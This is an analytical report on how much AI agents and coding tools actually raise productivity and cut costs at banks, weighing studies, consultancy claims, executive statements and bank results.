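Consultancies report much larger savings than the banks do. BCG's presentation claims that agents for identity checks, screening and monitoring have cut the cost of fighting financial crime by up to 50%. BCG advises banks on such projects, so it has a commercial interest in convincing them the savings are large.

The presentation attributes the result to one unnamed European bank. It gives no starting cost, period or control group, and no information about whether the bank detected more or less crime afterwards. One of the summary slides turns "up to 50%" at this single bank into 50% lower financial crime costs, in a list of what leading banks achieve. The summary also lists 40% higher efficiency in operations, while the detailed slide calls it 40% higher efficiency "potential".

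A bank that starts with a lot of manual work could save that much. If its investigators spend most of their time collecting documents and writing up innocent cases, agents could take over much of that work. But as with replacement B, a bank could also halve its costs by investigating half as many alerts. Outsiders cannot tell which happened without figures on detection.

BCG consultants were more cautious in November 2025, writing that real examples of value from AI in banks "are hard to find" and that results had been limited. Agents have improved since then, and the European bank may be one of the exceptions.

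None of these results comes from independent researchers. The figures for JPMorganChase and Bank of America come from presentations to investors, those for Axis Bank from an analyst's summary of its use of AI, and the 50% from a consultancy's own client work. BCG estimates that AI could eliminate 70% to 80% of repetitive tasks, such as checking that a file is complete, but expects it only to assist with expert tasks such as fraud investigations.

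## Writing and delivering software

Several large studies have found that AI helps programmers write much more code. But a bank benefits only when a change to its software reaches customers or staff and keeps working, and much of the increase disappears before that point. Results range from a slowdown to a tenfold gain because researchers and banks measure different stages of the work.

### From a request to a release

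The customer with the £60 charge would not have rung if the app had shown the shop's familiar name. Suppose the disputes team asks for that change. An engineer first designs it. She reads the existing code to find out where the name comes from, and decides what the app should show when the bank has no trading name on record.

She then writes the code and saves it in commits, small bundles of related changes that she can undo. When she has finished, she opens a pull request to ask colleagues to review the change before they merge it into the main version of the program. A reviewer might notice that printed statements use the same field and have no room for longer names.

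Next, automated tests and human testers try the new version on prepared cases. They should check, for example, that a fraudster can't make the app display the name of a well-known shop. A security check searches the code for weaknesses, such as a password left in it. Finally, a manager or committee approves the change, schedules it and makes sure the engineers can reverse it if it fails. The bank releases the new version to customers only after these steps.

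*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) divides AI coding tools into three generations. The first, autocomplete, suggests the next lines while the programmer types. It spread after GitHub, Microsoft's platform for storing and sharing code, launched Copilot in June 2022. Autocomplete speeds up the writing, but the programmer still has to know what she wants to write.

Interactive agents arrived in early 2025. The engineer describes a task, and the agent edits several files, runs the tests and corrects its own errors while she watches and approves the changes. Autonomous agents followed a few months later. An engineer can give one a written task and get back a finished pull request. Some products, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, can work in either mode.

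An autonomous agent could write the code and tests for the shop-name change overnight. The engineer would then spend her morning checking code instead of writing it. She or a colleague would still have to decide whether the bank's list of trading names is reliable, and somebody would still have to approve the release.

### Twice the coding speed, 18% more output

If AI speeds up only the writing of code, the gain in finished software depends on how much of the delivery time the writing takes up:

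gain in output = 1 ÷ (1 − *s* + *s* ÷ *k*) − 1

Here *s* is the share of delivery time spent on coding, and *k* is how many times faster coding becomes. Suppose coding takes 30% of the time and AI makes it twice as fast. Coding then takes 15% of the old delivery time and the other steps still take 70%, so each change takes 85% as long as before. The team can therefore deliver about 18% more changes in the same time (1 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.18).

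| Coding's share of delivery time | Coding twice as fast | Coding five times as fast | Coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 8% | 14% | 18% |
| 30% | 18% | 32% | 43% |
| 50% | 33% | 67% | 100% |

If coding takes 30% of the time needed to deliver software, a tool that wrote code instantly would raise output by only 43%. AI that merely doubled coding speed would raise output by nearly as much, 41%, if it also cut the time for everything else by a fifth.

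Other steps can also get slower. If review takes 15% of the original delivery time and AI-written code takes a third longer to review, the gain from doubling coding speed falls from 18% to 11%. The formula also assumes that engineers can spend the time they save on the remaining steps. If a few senior reviewers or a weekly approval meeting already limit how much the bank can release, faster coding mostly lengthens the queue for review or approval.

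### Exercises at ANZ, lines of code at Ant Group and opinions at BNY

*The Impact of AI Tool on Engineering at ANZ Bank* (Chatterjee, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that ANZ, one of Australia's four largest banks, ran in mid-2023. The bank randomly split volunteers into two groups and gave both the same six short exercises in Python, a common programming language. One group could use GitHub Copilot, while the other could search the web but not use Copilot. A week later the groups swapped and received six new exercises.

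The engineers reported their own times. Chatterjee and colleagues had 172 usable responses after removing 6 duplicates and 22 from people who had not solved the problem. The average time was 30.98 minutes without Copilot and 17.86 minutes with it, a reduction of 42%. Expressed as speed, the same result is a 73% increase in problems solved per hour.

Solutions written with Copilot passed about 13% more of the automated tests, but the difference was not statistically significant. A scan found significantly fewer bugs and signs of poor style in the Copilot solutions, though the sample was only 17. The scan found almost no security weaknesses in either group, but Chatterjee and colleagues point out that such short exercises left little room for any.

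More than 100 engineers took part in the six-week project, but they submitted only 200 responses. If 100 of them had attempted all twelve exercises, there would have been 1,200. Those who responded may have been the keenest, or may have reported mainly the exercises that went well. The times also look odd, because without Copilot, beginners in Python averaged 20 minutes per problem and advanced programmers 40. The advanced programmers may have chosen harder exercises, or the two groups may have timed themselves differently. The exercises also didn't require anyone to work with old banking code, pass a code review or get a release approved.

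*Generative AI and labour productivity* measured programmers' ordinary work at Ant Group, which runs the Alipay payment service. In September and October 2023, Ant gave a coding tool to 335 programmers in two departments. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, and a co-author at Ant matched these programmers with similar ones from a pool of 884 in other departments. Ant had not told anyone in that pool about the tool.

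Code output rose by an average of 55%, and by 67% among junior programmers (those with a year's experience or less), the only group with a significant gain. Experienced programmers asked the tool for far fewer suggestions but accepted about the same share of them as the juniors did, 15% to 20%. They may have gained less because they used the tool less, rather than because its suggestions were less useful to them.

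Only 11 to 18 percentage points of the increase came directly from code the AI wrote. The BIS economists think the rest probably came from time the tool freed for other programming, but it could also reflect differences between departments. In the raw figures, output rose by about a third among programmers with the tool and fell by a fifth in the control group, over a period that included a week's public holiday. (One passage appears to swap the names of the two groups, but their starting values show which is which.) The holiday should have slowed both groups, but a deadline in one of the two departments with the tool could explain part of the gap.

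The line count can also mislead, since the best solution to the shop-name problem might delete more lines than it adds.

In *Beyond the Commit*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,989 survey responses about GitHub Copilot from engineers at BNY. They found that 86% were satisfied or very satisfied with it, but about 60% estimated that it saved them less than an hour a week, which is less than 2.5% of a 40-hour week.

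The correlation between satisfaction and time saved was 0.34, so differences in time saved account for only about 12% of the variation in satisfaction. Nearly 400 engineers were very satisfied although they saved no more than half an hour a week. More than 100 others saved over two hours but were neutral or dissatisfied. A bank that treats satisfaction as a sign of productivity could therefore be badly wrong. The time savings are also guesses, because Chen and colleagues could not get reliable usage data for all engineers.

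Interviews with 11 BNY staff help explain why people can like a tool that saves them little time. Some no longer had to interrupt colleagues or search websites for help. One said that writing tests, which could take a day, now took an hour. But another said that improving existing code meant spending 70% to 80% of the time reading and 10% to 20% writing, so a tool that helps only with writing can save that engineer little time.

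Some interviewees worried about code that juniors produced with AI but did not fully understand, because reviewers spent extra time repairing it. Another said that the person who wrote most of a program knows where to look when it fails. If AI writes the program, the bank may have nobody who knows where to look when a payment system breaks.

The ANZ and BNY results can both be right. If an engineer spends two hours a week on tasks like the ANZ exercises, a 42% reduction saves her about 50 minutes. However, newer tools have surpassed those in all three studies. The Ant and ANZ experiments date from 2023, and BNY's survey, though published in 2026, did not cover the newer agents. The results are therefore a poor guide to how fast engineers work today. But any study of the newer tools that relies on short exercises, lines of code or opinions will have the same limitations.

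### METR's slowdown and Microsoft's busy weeks

The best-known negative result comes from outside banking. In early 2025, METR, the evaluation organisation whose study participants misjudged their own speed, asked experienced developers of open-source software (programs whose code anyone can read) to list tasks they planned to do. It then randomly chose the tasks they could use AI for. According to METR (2026), tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

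METR began a new experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. For those ten, tasks now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI had no effect.

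METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because developers were reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to join the study because they would have had to do half their work without it. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do by hand. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the others, so it saves 25% overall. If she withholds four of the five tasks that AI speeds up from the experiment, the measured saving on the remaining six is only 8%.

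METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more developers. Some participants ran several AI agents at once or did other work while they waited, so they could not say how long each task had taken. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much. The 19% slowdown describes experienced developers using early-2025 tools on code they knew well, so a bank should not cite it as evidence about today's agents. The follow-up data are too weak to show what change in speed a bank should expect instead.

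In *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, Microsoft researchers Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026) followed 16,223 of the company's engineers for 43 weeks in 2025. They compared each engineer's output across weeks with different levels of Copilot use, which avoided the problem of taking AI away. Engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in the weeks when they used Copilot most than in weeks when they did not use it, after adjusting for the hours they spent in coding programs and web browsers. The increase was 21% with low use and 39% with moderate use, so heavy use added little beyond moderate use.

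Heilman and colleagues tested whether engineers simply use Copilot more in productive weeks. They looked at the same engineers' use of AI in programs such as Word and Outlook, which hardly predicted their pull requests. An engineer's use of Copilot also made almost no difference to her teammates' output, as it would have if a shared deadline had been driving both Copilot use and output. The effect was largest for pull requests that changed seven or more files, so engineers were probably not just splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

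These checks cannot rule out the effects of easier tasks or bursts of motivation in particular weeks. An engineer who spends a week tracing an obscure fault may have little use for code suggestions and complete no pull requests, regardless of how good Copilot is. Microsoft also sells the tool, though its researchers describe the study's limits openly. The study counted completed pull requests, not releases.

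### Seventeen times the code, 1.3 times the releases

Demirer and colleagues measured each stage separately, using public GitHub records of more than 100,000 developers and data on when each began using AI tools. They compared each new user with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year could have been using AI privately. The table shows the estimated increases 21 to 30 weeks after developers adopted each generation of tools.

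| What developers produced | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 2.8 times as many |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 2.5 times as many |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 1.5 times as many |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured | 1.3 times as many |

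With all three generations of AI tools combined, developers made 180% more commits. Releases rose by only 30%, a figure that covers just the first two generations because autonomous agents, the third, could not issue releases. These agents increased pull requests more than commits because they create pull requests themselves.

Programmers often try a new tool just before a busy period, which could exaggerate its effect. Demirer and colleagues therefore ran the same analysis on Docker, a popular tool without AI. Its users made 23% more commits in the long run, compared with 109% for interactive agents, so timing is unlikely to explain most of the rise in commits. The estimated 20% rise in releases is less certain, because even a small bias would matter much more for an effect of that size. It also varied by tool. Interactive use of Claude Code was associated with 29% more releases, while the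 estimates for two other products were close to zero.

The percentages also exaggerate an employer's total gain, because they give every developer equal weight. Suppose one developer goes from one commit a week to two, and another goes from 100 to 110. The average increase is 55%, but their combined commits rise by only 11%, from 101 to 112. In the study, interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. A bank whose engineers code full-time would probably see an increase closer to 62%.

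Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to extra code being a poor substitute for human work at the next stage, such as review. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two at 0.25. An elasticity of zero would mean they are useful only in fixed proportions, like buses and drivers, while a value above one would mean either can largely replace the other.

In their model, so low a value puts a ceiling on the gain. Suppose 1% more code at first raises the next stage's output by 0.3%. If the people at that stage put in no more effort than before, even an unlimited supply of code multiplies its output by only

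(1 − 0.3)^(0.25 ÷ (0.25 − 1)) = 0.7^(−1/3) ≈ 1.13

That is a gain of 13%, compared with 43% in the earlier example where coding took no time. In that example, engineers could spend the time they saved on the other steps, which they cannot do here. A bank that buys coding agents but doesn't change staffing for review, testing and approval may therefore miss most of the possible gain.

More releases do not guarantee more use either. Since mid-2025, developers have published many more new apps in Apple's App Store and Google's Chrome Web Store. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in either store, or in the two others studied. A bank's app already has users, but the bank can still add features that few of them want.

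Bank software usually has more controls than public GitHub projects. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) comes closer to a bank's situation, using data on the internal work of 718 firms up to March 2026. It compares firms that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. After firms adopted coding agents, their engineers added 30% more lines of code, made 20% more commits and opened 23% more pull requests. These increases are smaller than those on GitHub, partly because the averages include engineers who did not use the agents.

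Chen and Stratton also counted the tasks that firms marked as resolved, which they do once the code is in use. The number rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but the change was not statistically significant, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. The tasks did not appear to have become larger, so a change in task size is unlikely to have hidden a gain. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

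The agents may still have increased output. If coding takes 30% of delivery time and becomes 30% faster, the formula gives 7% more output. Chen and Stratton's results are compatible with a gain of that size or with no gain, but not with a 30% rise in finished work at the average firm.

All these studies lag behind the technology. Among the first developers to adopt Claude Code, the increase in commits grew sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. Developers who adopted autocomplete in 2022 saw no such growth while its underlying model stayed the same. Code from better models may also need less review, and the models may do more of the testing, which would increase the number of releases as well. Current agents could therefore have larger effects than these studies estimate, but a bank will find out only if it counts finished changes.

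### What happens to AI code after merging

Extra code has little value if engineers soon have to remove it. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) examined 37,623 pull requests in public GitHub projects from December 2024 to July 2025. Most came from five autonomous agents, and about 4,000 came from humans. Kraishan checked whether developers reverted, or undid, merged changes within 90 days.

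| Author of the change | Share reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% |
| Humans | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed from human programmers by more than chance could easily explain. They differed more from each other than either did from the humans, so a bank learns little from an average for "AI code". All five products have changed since then, and the ranking may have too.

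Kraishan also searched the new code for patterns that often indicate a security weakness, such as a password written into the program. At least one such pattern appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the humans'. The share was 9.5% for Claude Code, but its typical pull request was about eight times as long as the others, which gave it more chances to contain one. The search does not show whether an attacker could exploit the patterns it found, and it misses flaws that depend on how several parts of a system interact.

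Agents may also have received simpler tasks than humans, because their users chose which tasks to give them. Reviewers had already filtered out much of the weaker code. Kraishan's figures imply that projects had merged 76% of the human pull requests and 83% of those from Codex, but only 43% of those from Copilot. People may still have had to read the unmerged ones. Copilot's pull requests with review records received an average of 3.6 human reviews each.

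A bank also has to consider volume. Suppose it merges 1,000 changes a month and reverts 11.5% of them, or 115. If AI raises the number of changes by 65% to 1,650 and their quality stays the same, the bank will revert about 190. At the rate for Codex, it would revert about 100, fewer than before the increase. The agent's error rate therefore matters as much as its speed. A bad change can also cause an outage or wrong balances before anybody reverts it, and some faults appear only at the end of a quarter or tax year, after a 90-day check would have finished.

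### From 10% at JPMorganChase to tenfold at Citizens

Banks' own claims vary even more than the studies' findings. Lori Beer, JPMorganChase's global chief information officer, said in March 2025 that a coding assistant had raised the productivity of tens of thousands of engineers by 10% to 20%, according to Reuters' *JPMorgan engineers’ efficiency jumps as much as 20% from using coding assistant* (2025). National Mortgage News reported that Bank of America claims a 20% gain for its 18,000 developers. After a pilot, Citizens, a regional American bank, considered a tenfold increase in engineering productivity likely, according to PYMNTS's *Citizens Bank Mobilizes AI to Target $450 Million Operational Savings by 2028* (2026).

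None of these reports describes how the bank measured productivity or whether it had a control group. The claims could still all be true if the banks counted different things. On GitHub, the same developers changed 17 times as many lines of code and issued 1.3 times as many releases. A bank that counted lines of code could therefore report a much larger gain than one that counted releases, even if AI had helped both equally.

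A tenfold increase in finished software would require each change to take a tenth of the time. Faster coding alone could achieve that only if coding took up at least 90% of delivery time, which is implausible for a bank with reviews, security checks and approvals. Citizens may have counted code or completed coding tasks rather than finished software, or its pilot may have used AI throughout the process, perhaps on a new program with few connections to old systems. Pilots also tend to attract keen engineers and quick decisions from managers. The tenfold figure is a forecast for later use across the bank's engineering teams, not a result from them.

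The delivery formula offers one possible explanation for why Bank of America's 20% gain in coding produces only 2.5% more project work. Coding 20% faster has that effect if coding makes up about 15% of the work, which fits the BNY engineer's estimate of 10% to 20%.

JPMorganChase's budget shows a similar gap. The bank's *2026 Company Update Transcript* (2026) puts technology spending for the year at about $19.8 billion and efficiencies found at about $600 million, or 3% of that spending. Only some of those efficiencies are related to AI. Engineers' salaries are only part of the spending, so this does not contradict a 10% to 20% gain in their work.

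Part of the difference between the two banks is probably also real progress, since Beer spoke when autocomplete and chat were still the main tools and interactive agents were only starting to spread, while Citizens reported its pilot in July 2026. But differences between organisations remain large even with recent tools. In *Beyond the copilot*, Relyea, Lunawat and colleagues (2026) report that some organisations have doubled productivity across substantial parts of their teams, while others have seen little effect or even losses. The successful ones had changed their processes and roles, and had built ways to check code as fast as AI produced it. The article comes from McKinsey, which advises companies on such changes, but its explanation agrees with Chen and Stratton's evidence on review.

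The banks' percentages all leave out the cost of the tools. Most businesses are exceeding their AI budgets as their software teams rely more on automated coding, according to McKinsey research reported by Gross (2026) in *Enterprises keep betting on coding agents despite lackluster results*. If an engineer costs a bank $200,000 a year and her AI tools cost $20,000, the first 10% of extra output only covers the cost of the tools.

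The figures also depend on which employees a bank allows to write code. PYMNTS's *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build* (2026) reported in November that Goldman Sachs had restricted Claude Code and GitHub's coding tools largely to engineers and quantitative specialists, while BNY took the opposite approach. If a payments clerk builds her own tool with AI, she may save her team hours of work, but measures of engineers' productivity would not include that saving. If the tool handles customer data, an engineer has to review it, which leaves less time for the bank's main systems.

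## Whether the gains reach bank accounts

Investors usually judge a bank's efficiency by its cost-income ratio, which is its operating costs divided by its income. A lower ratio is better. The gains that banks claim from AI are small compared with the effects of other factors on this ratio, such as interest rates and bonuses, so readers can't tell from published accounts whether the claims are true.

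### From released time to lower costs

Suppose a bank has an income of $10 billion a year and costs of $6 billion, half of which is pay. AI frees 5% of its employees' time, for which the bank pays $150 million a year. The bank spends $100 million a year on the AI, including licences, computing and engineers.

The $150 million becomes a cashable saving, meaning one that lowers spending, only if the bank pays for fewer hours. Spending can take time to fall, because severance pay for any redundancies raises costs first, and the rent on a half-empty office stays the same until the lease ends.

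The table shows what happens to the ratio in several cases. Profit here is income minus operating costs, before loan losses and tax.

| What happens | Costs ($m) | Income ($m) | Cost-income ratio | Profit ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 6,000 | 10,000 | 60.0% | 4,000 |
| Bank pays for 5% fewer hours | 5,950 | 10,000 | 59.5% | 4,050 |
| Bank pays for 5% fewer hours and cuts prices by $50m | 5,950 | 9,950 | 59.8% | 4,000 |
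| Staff do extra work that brings in nothing | 6,100 | 10,000 | 61.0% | 3,900 |
| Staff do extra work that brings in $200m | 6,100 | 10,200 | 59.8% | 4,100 |
| No AI, but higher interest rates add 5% to income | 6,000 | 10,500 | 57.1% | 4,500 |

Even if the bank cuts its payroll costs for every hour the AI saves, the ratio falls by only half a point. If the AI supplier then raises its prices and the annual bill reaches $150 million, the bank saves nothing.

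Extra work can be worth more than a saving. In the example, the bank earns $50 million more by keeping its staff and bringing in $200 million of new business than by cutting hours, although its ratio is slightly worse. But some extra work brings in no money. Investigators who use the time AI frees up to look into more money-laundering alerts may catch more criminals, but the bank's ratio still rises because it has to pay for the AI.

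Competition can also pass the gain on to customers. BCG's *From Branches to Bots* (2025) forecasts how large this effect could be by comparing retail banking worldwide in 2030 with and without widespread AI. With AI, costs are $1.6 trillion instead of $2.6 trillion, but income is $3.1 trillion instead of $3.8 trillion, because banks charge customers less and spend part of the savings on winning new ones. Profit rises by roughly a third of a trillion dollars, so banks keep about a third of what they save. The cost-income ratio still falls from 68% to 50%, a far larger improvement than any bank has yet credited to AI.

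Experience with earlier technology is a reason to treat such forecasts with caution. Banks have saved money by closing branches and moving customers online, but BCG reports that spending on IT, compliance and controls has grown by more than those savings. Many traditional banks still have a cost-to-income ratio above 60%, compared with about 35% at well-run digital banks.

### Higher income without higher productivity

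A bank's income can rise without anyone working faster. Suppose a bank has $200 billion of loans, funded by deposits. Interest rates go up, and the bank earns one percentage point more on the loans but pays depositors only 0.75 points more. Its income rises by $500 million a year, the same increase as in the last row of the table, while its staff handle the same accounts and calls as before.

Results for the third quarter of 2026 show how large such effects can be. Lattof (2026) reports in *Citizens Bank Increases Stock Buyback After Earnings Call* that the bank's net interest income (interest earned minus interest paid) rose 13% from a year earlier to $1.6 billion. That is about $180 million more in one quarter, or over $700 million at an annual rate, compared with a 2028 savings target of $450 million that covers AI and much else. Citizens may have earned some of the extra interest by lending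 more, but either way its ratio could improve a good deal before the savings arrive.

Lloyds is a similar case. Lloyds Banking Group's *2026 Q3 Interim Management Statement* (2026) reports that underlying net interest income and other income both rose by 10% in the first nine months of 2026, and that the bank expects a cost-income ratio below 50% for the year. Income growth of 10% would cut a ratio from 55% to 50% if costs stayed the same. Lloyds also controlled its spending, and Norman (2026), in *Lloyds beats profit expectations after tightening costs*, links this to the better-than-expected profit. Pre-tax profit rose by 42%, partly because the bank set aside less money to compensate customers for past failings.

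Trading income can swing even more. Xinhua's *U.S. banks post mixed Q3 results* (2026) reported that Goldman Sachs had its second-best quarter ever for revenue after its equities trading income jumped by 72%. A bank's ratio for such a quarter would reflect a busy stock market, so it would not be proof that AI works.

At JPMorganChase, the ratio of expenses to revenue worsened to 53.6% in the third quarter, from 51.5% a year earlier. Revenue rose by 8% to $50.9 billion, but expenses rose by 12% to $27.3 billion, according to 金融界's *摩根大通(JPM.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese report on the bank's results call. A year earlier, revenue had been $47.12 billion on the same basis and expenses $24.28 billion, according to finanzen.at's *JPMorgan Chase Aktie*. A loss on investment securities explains part of the increase in the ratio, but without it the ratio would still have been 53.0%.

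Jeremy Barnum, JPMorganChase's chief financial officer, attributed the higher expenses mainly to costs that rise with business volumes and revenue, hiring in client-facing roles and wage inflation. AI may have kept expenses from rising faster, so the increase does not show that AI failed at the bank.

Barnum also expects net interest income outside the trading business to reach about $107 billion in 2027, roughly $5 billion above its current annual rate. About a quarter of that increase, or $1.25 billion, comes from expected rises in interest rates. This is about twice the $600 million of efficiencies that the bank has found in its 2026 technology budget.

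### Two billion dollars to pay for two billion dollars

Executives have put a money value on AI, but their figures can seldom be traced to the accounts. The table shows figures for five banks, taken from Maricic's *listen for the AI number on next week's bank calls* (2026), PYMNTS and S&P Global (2026).

| Bank | Value given | Estimate or target | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorganChase | About $2 billion, against $2 billion spent | Estimate, June 2025 | AI |
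| Bank of America | $800 million, against $400 million spent | Estimate, September 2026 | 130 to 140 AI projects |
| Citizens | $450 million | Target for 2028 | AI, other technology and a simpler business |
| Santander | 1 point off the cost-income ratio | Target for 2028 | AI |
| UniCredit | Costs 1% lower each year | Target to 2028 | AI and other technology |

Jamie Dimon said JPMorganChase gets "benefits around $2 billion to pay for the $2 billion". Taken literally, the benefits cover the spending and leave nothing over. They equal about 2% of the bank's planned total spending of $105 billion in 2026, and a tenth of its technology budget of about $19.8 billion. They probably include extra revenue and avoided fraud losses, since the bank says most of the value it can measure comes from older machine learning in fraud and marketing.

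If all $2 billion did reduce costs, the bank's ratio of costs to revenue would be about one percentage point lower than without AI, because its revenue is running at about $204 billion a year. The ratio rose by two points between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026 for other reasons, so an outsider could not tell from the accounts alone whether AI had saved the $2 billion.

Meanwhile, the bank planned to spend $9 billion more in 2026 than in the previous year, and a quarter of the increase, about $2.25 billion, was for technology and related investments, Financial Planning reported. That is more than the whole benefit Dimon described. Analysts expect expenses of about $114 billion in 2027, and the bank said its own first estimate was close to that.

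Bank of America's figures look better, with $800 million back for $400 million spent. But in the remark Maricic quotes, Brian Moynihan, the chief executive, did not make clear whether the amounts are annual. If the bank spent $400 million once and gains $800 million every year, the projects are very successful. If it has to spend $400 million every year, the net gain is $400 million a year. If both amounts are totals since the projects began, the annual gain could be much smaller.

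Citizens' $450 million target belongs to a programme called Reimagine the Bank. Aunoy Banerjee, the bank's chief financial officer, said the programme aimed to adopt new technologies across the bank and simplify the business model. If Citizens dropped an unprofitable product, the saving could count towards the target even if AI played no part.

Santander is unusual in stating how much of its planned efficiency gain it expects from AI. It plans to cut its cost-income ratio by 9.3 percentage points, to 36%, and expects AI to contribute one point. That is about a ninth of the improvement, even in a plan that executives wrote to impress investors.

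Lloyds has given AI a central role in its strategy to 2030, according to PYMNTS's *Lloyds Banking Group Mobilizes 800 AI Models to Slash Costs* (2026). The headline figure is 800 models, but a bank could double that number without saving any money.

The most encouraging evidence from banks' accounts comes from Europe. S&P Global reports that total costs at a selection of the largest European banks fell by almost 2% in 2025, after rising by 4.9% in 2024. These figures measure actual spending, unlike estimates of hours saved. Maria Parra, who rates European banks at Morningstar DBRS, said efficiencies from technology and AI were already significantly reducing their operating costs.

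Totals for the whole group of banks do not show how much of the slowdown in cost growth AI caused. S&P Global attributes the slowdown mainly to weaker growth in staff costs, which can also result from lower inflation or smaller bonuses. Nuria Álvarez, an analyst at Renta4Banco, thinks AI is raising costs for now because banks are spending so much on it. Comparing banks that adopted AI heavily with similar banks that did not would help to settle the disagreement.

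Analysts' forecasts for the same banks also rely on income growth. They expect revenue to grow by 9.4% in the two years to 2028 and costs by 2.3%, which would improve the typical bank's ratio by about two points. AI may be one reason costs rise so slowly, but most of the improvement will disappear if revenue falls short.

### Many firms report gains, few report amounts

Surveys are more positive than the accounts. In Lloyds' latest survey, 59% of financial institutions reported productivity gains from AI over the previous 12 months, up from 32% in 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *Number of UK banks reporting AI-driven productivity improvements doubles*. Half planned to increase their spending on AI.

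Such a large rise probably reflects real progress, since many projects moved from pilots into daily use in that time. But the question doesn't measure the size of the gains, so a firm where AI saves one team an hour a week can answer yes, as can one that has cut its costs by 5%. Only 21% said AI was directly driving growth in their business, up from 8%. Lloyds, which ran the survey, is a keen user of AI.

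The same article reports a forecast by Zopa Bank and Juniper Research that UK banks could break even on AI over five years, investing £1.8 billion and saving the same amount. The forecast also includes 187 million hours saved. If both figures cover the same period, each hour saved is worth less than £10, well below what a bank pays for an hour of work. Either many of the saved hours don't reduce costs, or the two figures measure different things.

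Infosys, an Indian company that sells technology services to banks, analysed 400 of the world's largest banks. It found that 59% of the AI projects they had put into use were adding business value, Deccan Herald reported. (The Lloyds figure is also 59%, but Lloyds counted firms rather than projects.) The number of projects that banks cancelled before putting them into use rose by 33%.

Those cancelled projects are missing from the 59%. If a bank starts 100 projects, cancels 20 and gets value from 59% of the rest, 47 have succeeded, and the bank has still spent money on the other 53. But an increase in cancellations can be a good sign, because a bank that stops weak projects early wastes less on them. The 33% is also hard to interpret without the starting number, because a rise from three cancellations to four is a rise of 33%.

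In November 2025, BCG saw few real examples of value from AI in banks, and it found much the same in business generally. In its survey of 1,250 companies across industries, 5% were getting value from AI at scale, 35% had limited success and 60% were not getting value at scale. The results differ from those of the Lloyds survey partly because Lloyds counted gains of any size, while BCG looked for value at scale.

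Maricic's team searched 919 earnings calls, held since January 2023 by 60 large financial firms listed in the United States, for specific figures on what AI had saved or earned. Only one firm, the data company S&P Global, had given one, valuing a transcription tool at about $9 million a year. Analysts had asked for such a figure 29 times without getting one. The count excludes JPMorganChase's $2 billion and Bank of America's $800 million because Dimon and Moynihan gave those figures at investor conferences. It would also exclude a target such as the one at Citizens.

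Maricic runs a company that helps financial firms get a better return on their AI spending, so he benefits if they worry about that return. His count is still informative, because banks usually like telling investors about savings. Executives say the difficulty is in measuring them. Barnum told analysts in October 2025 that savings from AI were "hard to prove", and David Solomon, the chief executive of Goldman Sachs, said in January 2026 that the bank lacked "the full confidence" to publish figures.

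Their explanation is believable. A bank that introduces AI, reorganises a department and replaces an old computer system in the same year cannot easily tell which change saved money. Executives also have reason to be careful about giving a number that investors will ask about every quarter. The silence is therefore weak evidence that the savings are small, and stronger evidence that banks have not set up their projects to measure them.

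### Costs first, gains later

Optimists say large gains are not yet visible because of what economists call the productivity J-curve, named after the shape of a graph that dips before it climbs. A bank that adopts a new technology first has to connect it to old systems, clean up its data, retrain staff and redesign their work. The bank records most of this as a cost straight away, but the benefits come later, when the new way of working is in place.

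Suppose a bank spends $100 million a year for three years on such preparations. From the fourth year, AI saves it $80 million a year and costs $30 million a year to run. The bank then gains $50 million a year, so it recovers the original $300 million at the end of the ninth year. An analyst who looked at its accounts in the third year would see only the costs.

Computers followed a similar course. Maricic quotes the economist Robert Solow, who wrote in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere "but in the productivity statistics". In a 1994 survey of 99 completed projects to redesign how companies worked, 67% had produced mediocre, marginal or failed results. Yet American productivity growth accelerated later in the 1990s, and roughly two-thirds of the acceleration came from computers and related technology. A high rate of failed AI projects today therefore does not rule out large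 gains later.

But the comparison uses a technology already known to have succeeded. A technology that never pays for itself also starts with high costs and no visible benefit, so the two look the same for the first few years.

### A 428-basis-point fall in return on equity

Kikuchi (2026), in *The Innovation Tax*, reports the first half of the J-curve in American banks. Kikuchi estimates that adopting generative AI lowered banks' return on equity, which is profit as a percentage of shareholders' capital, by 4.28 percentage points. The estimated drop was 1.29 points for the largest quarter of banks and 5.17 for the rest.

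Kikuchi compares the adopters with a weighted mix of other banks, choosing the weights so that the mix closely follows the adopters' results before adoption. This method, synthetic difference-in-differences, is a refined version of the matched control group, but it cannot remove the effect of other events that affected the adopters more than the other banks.

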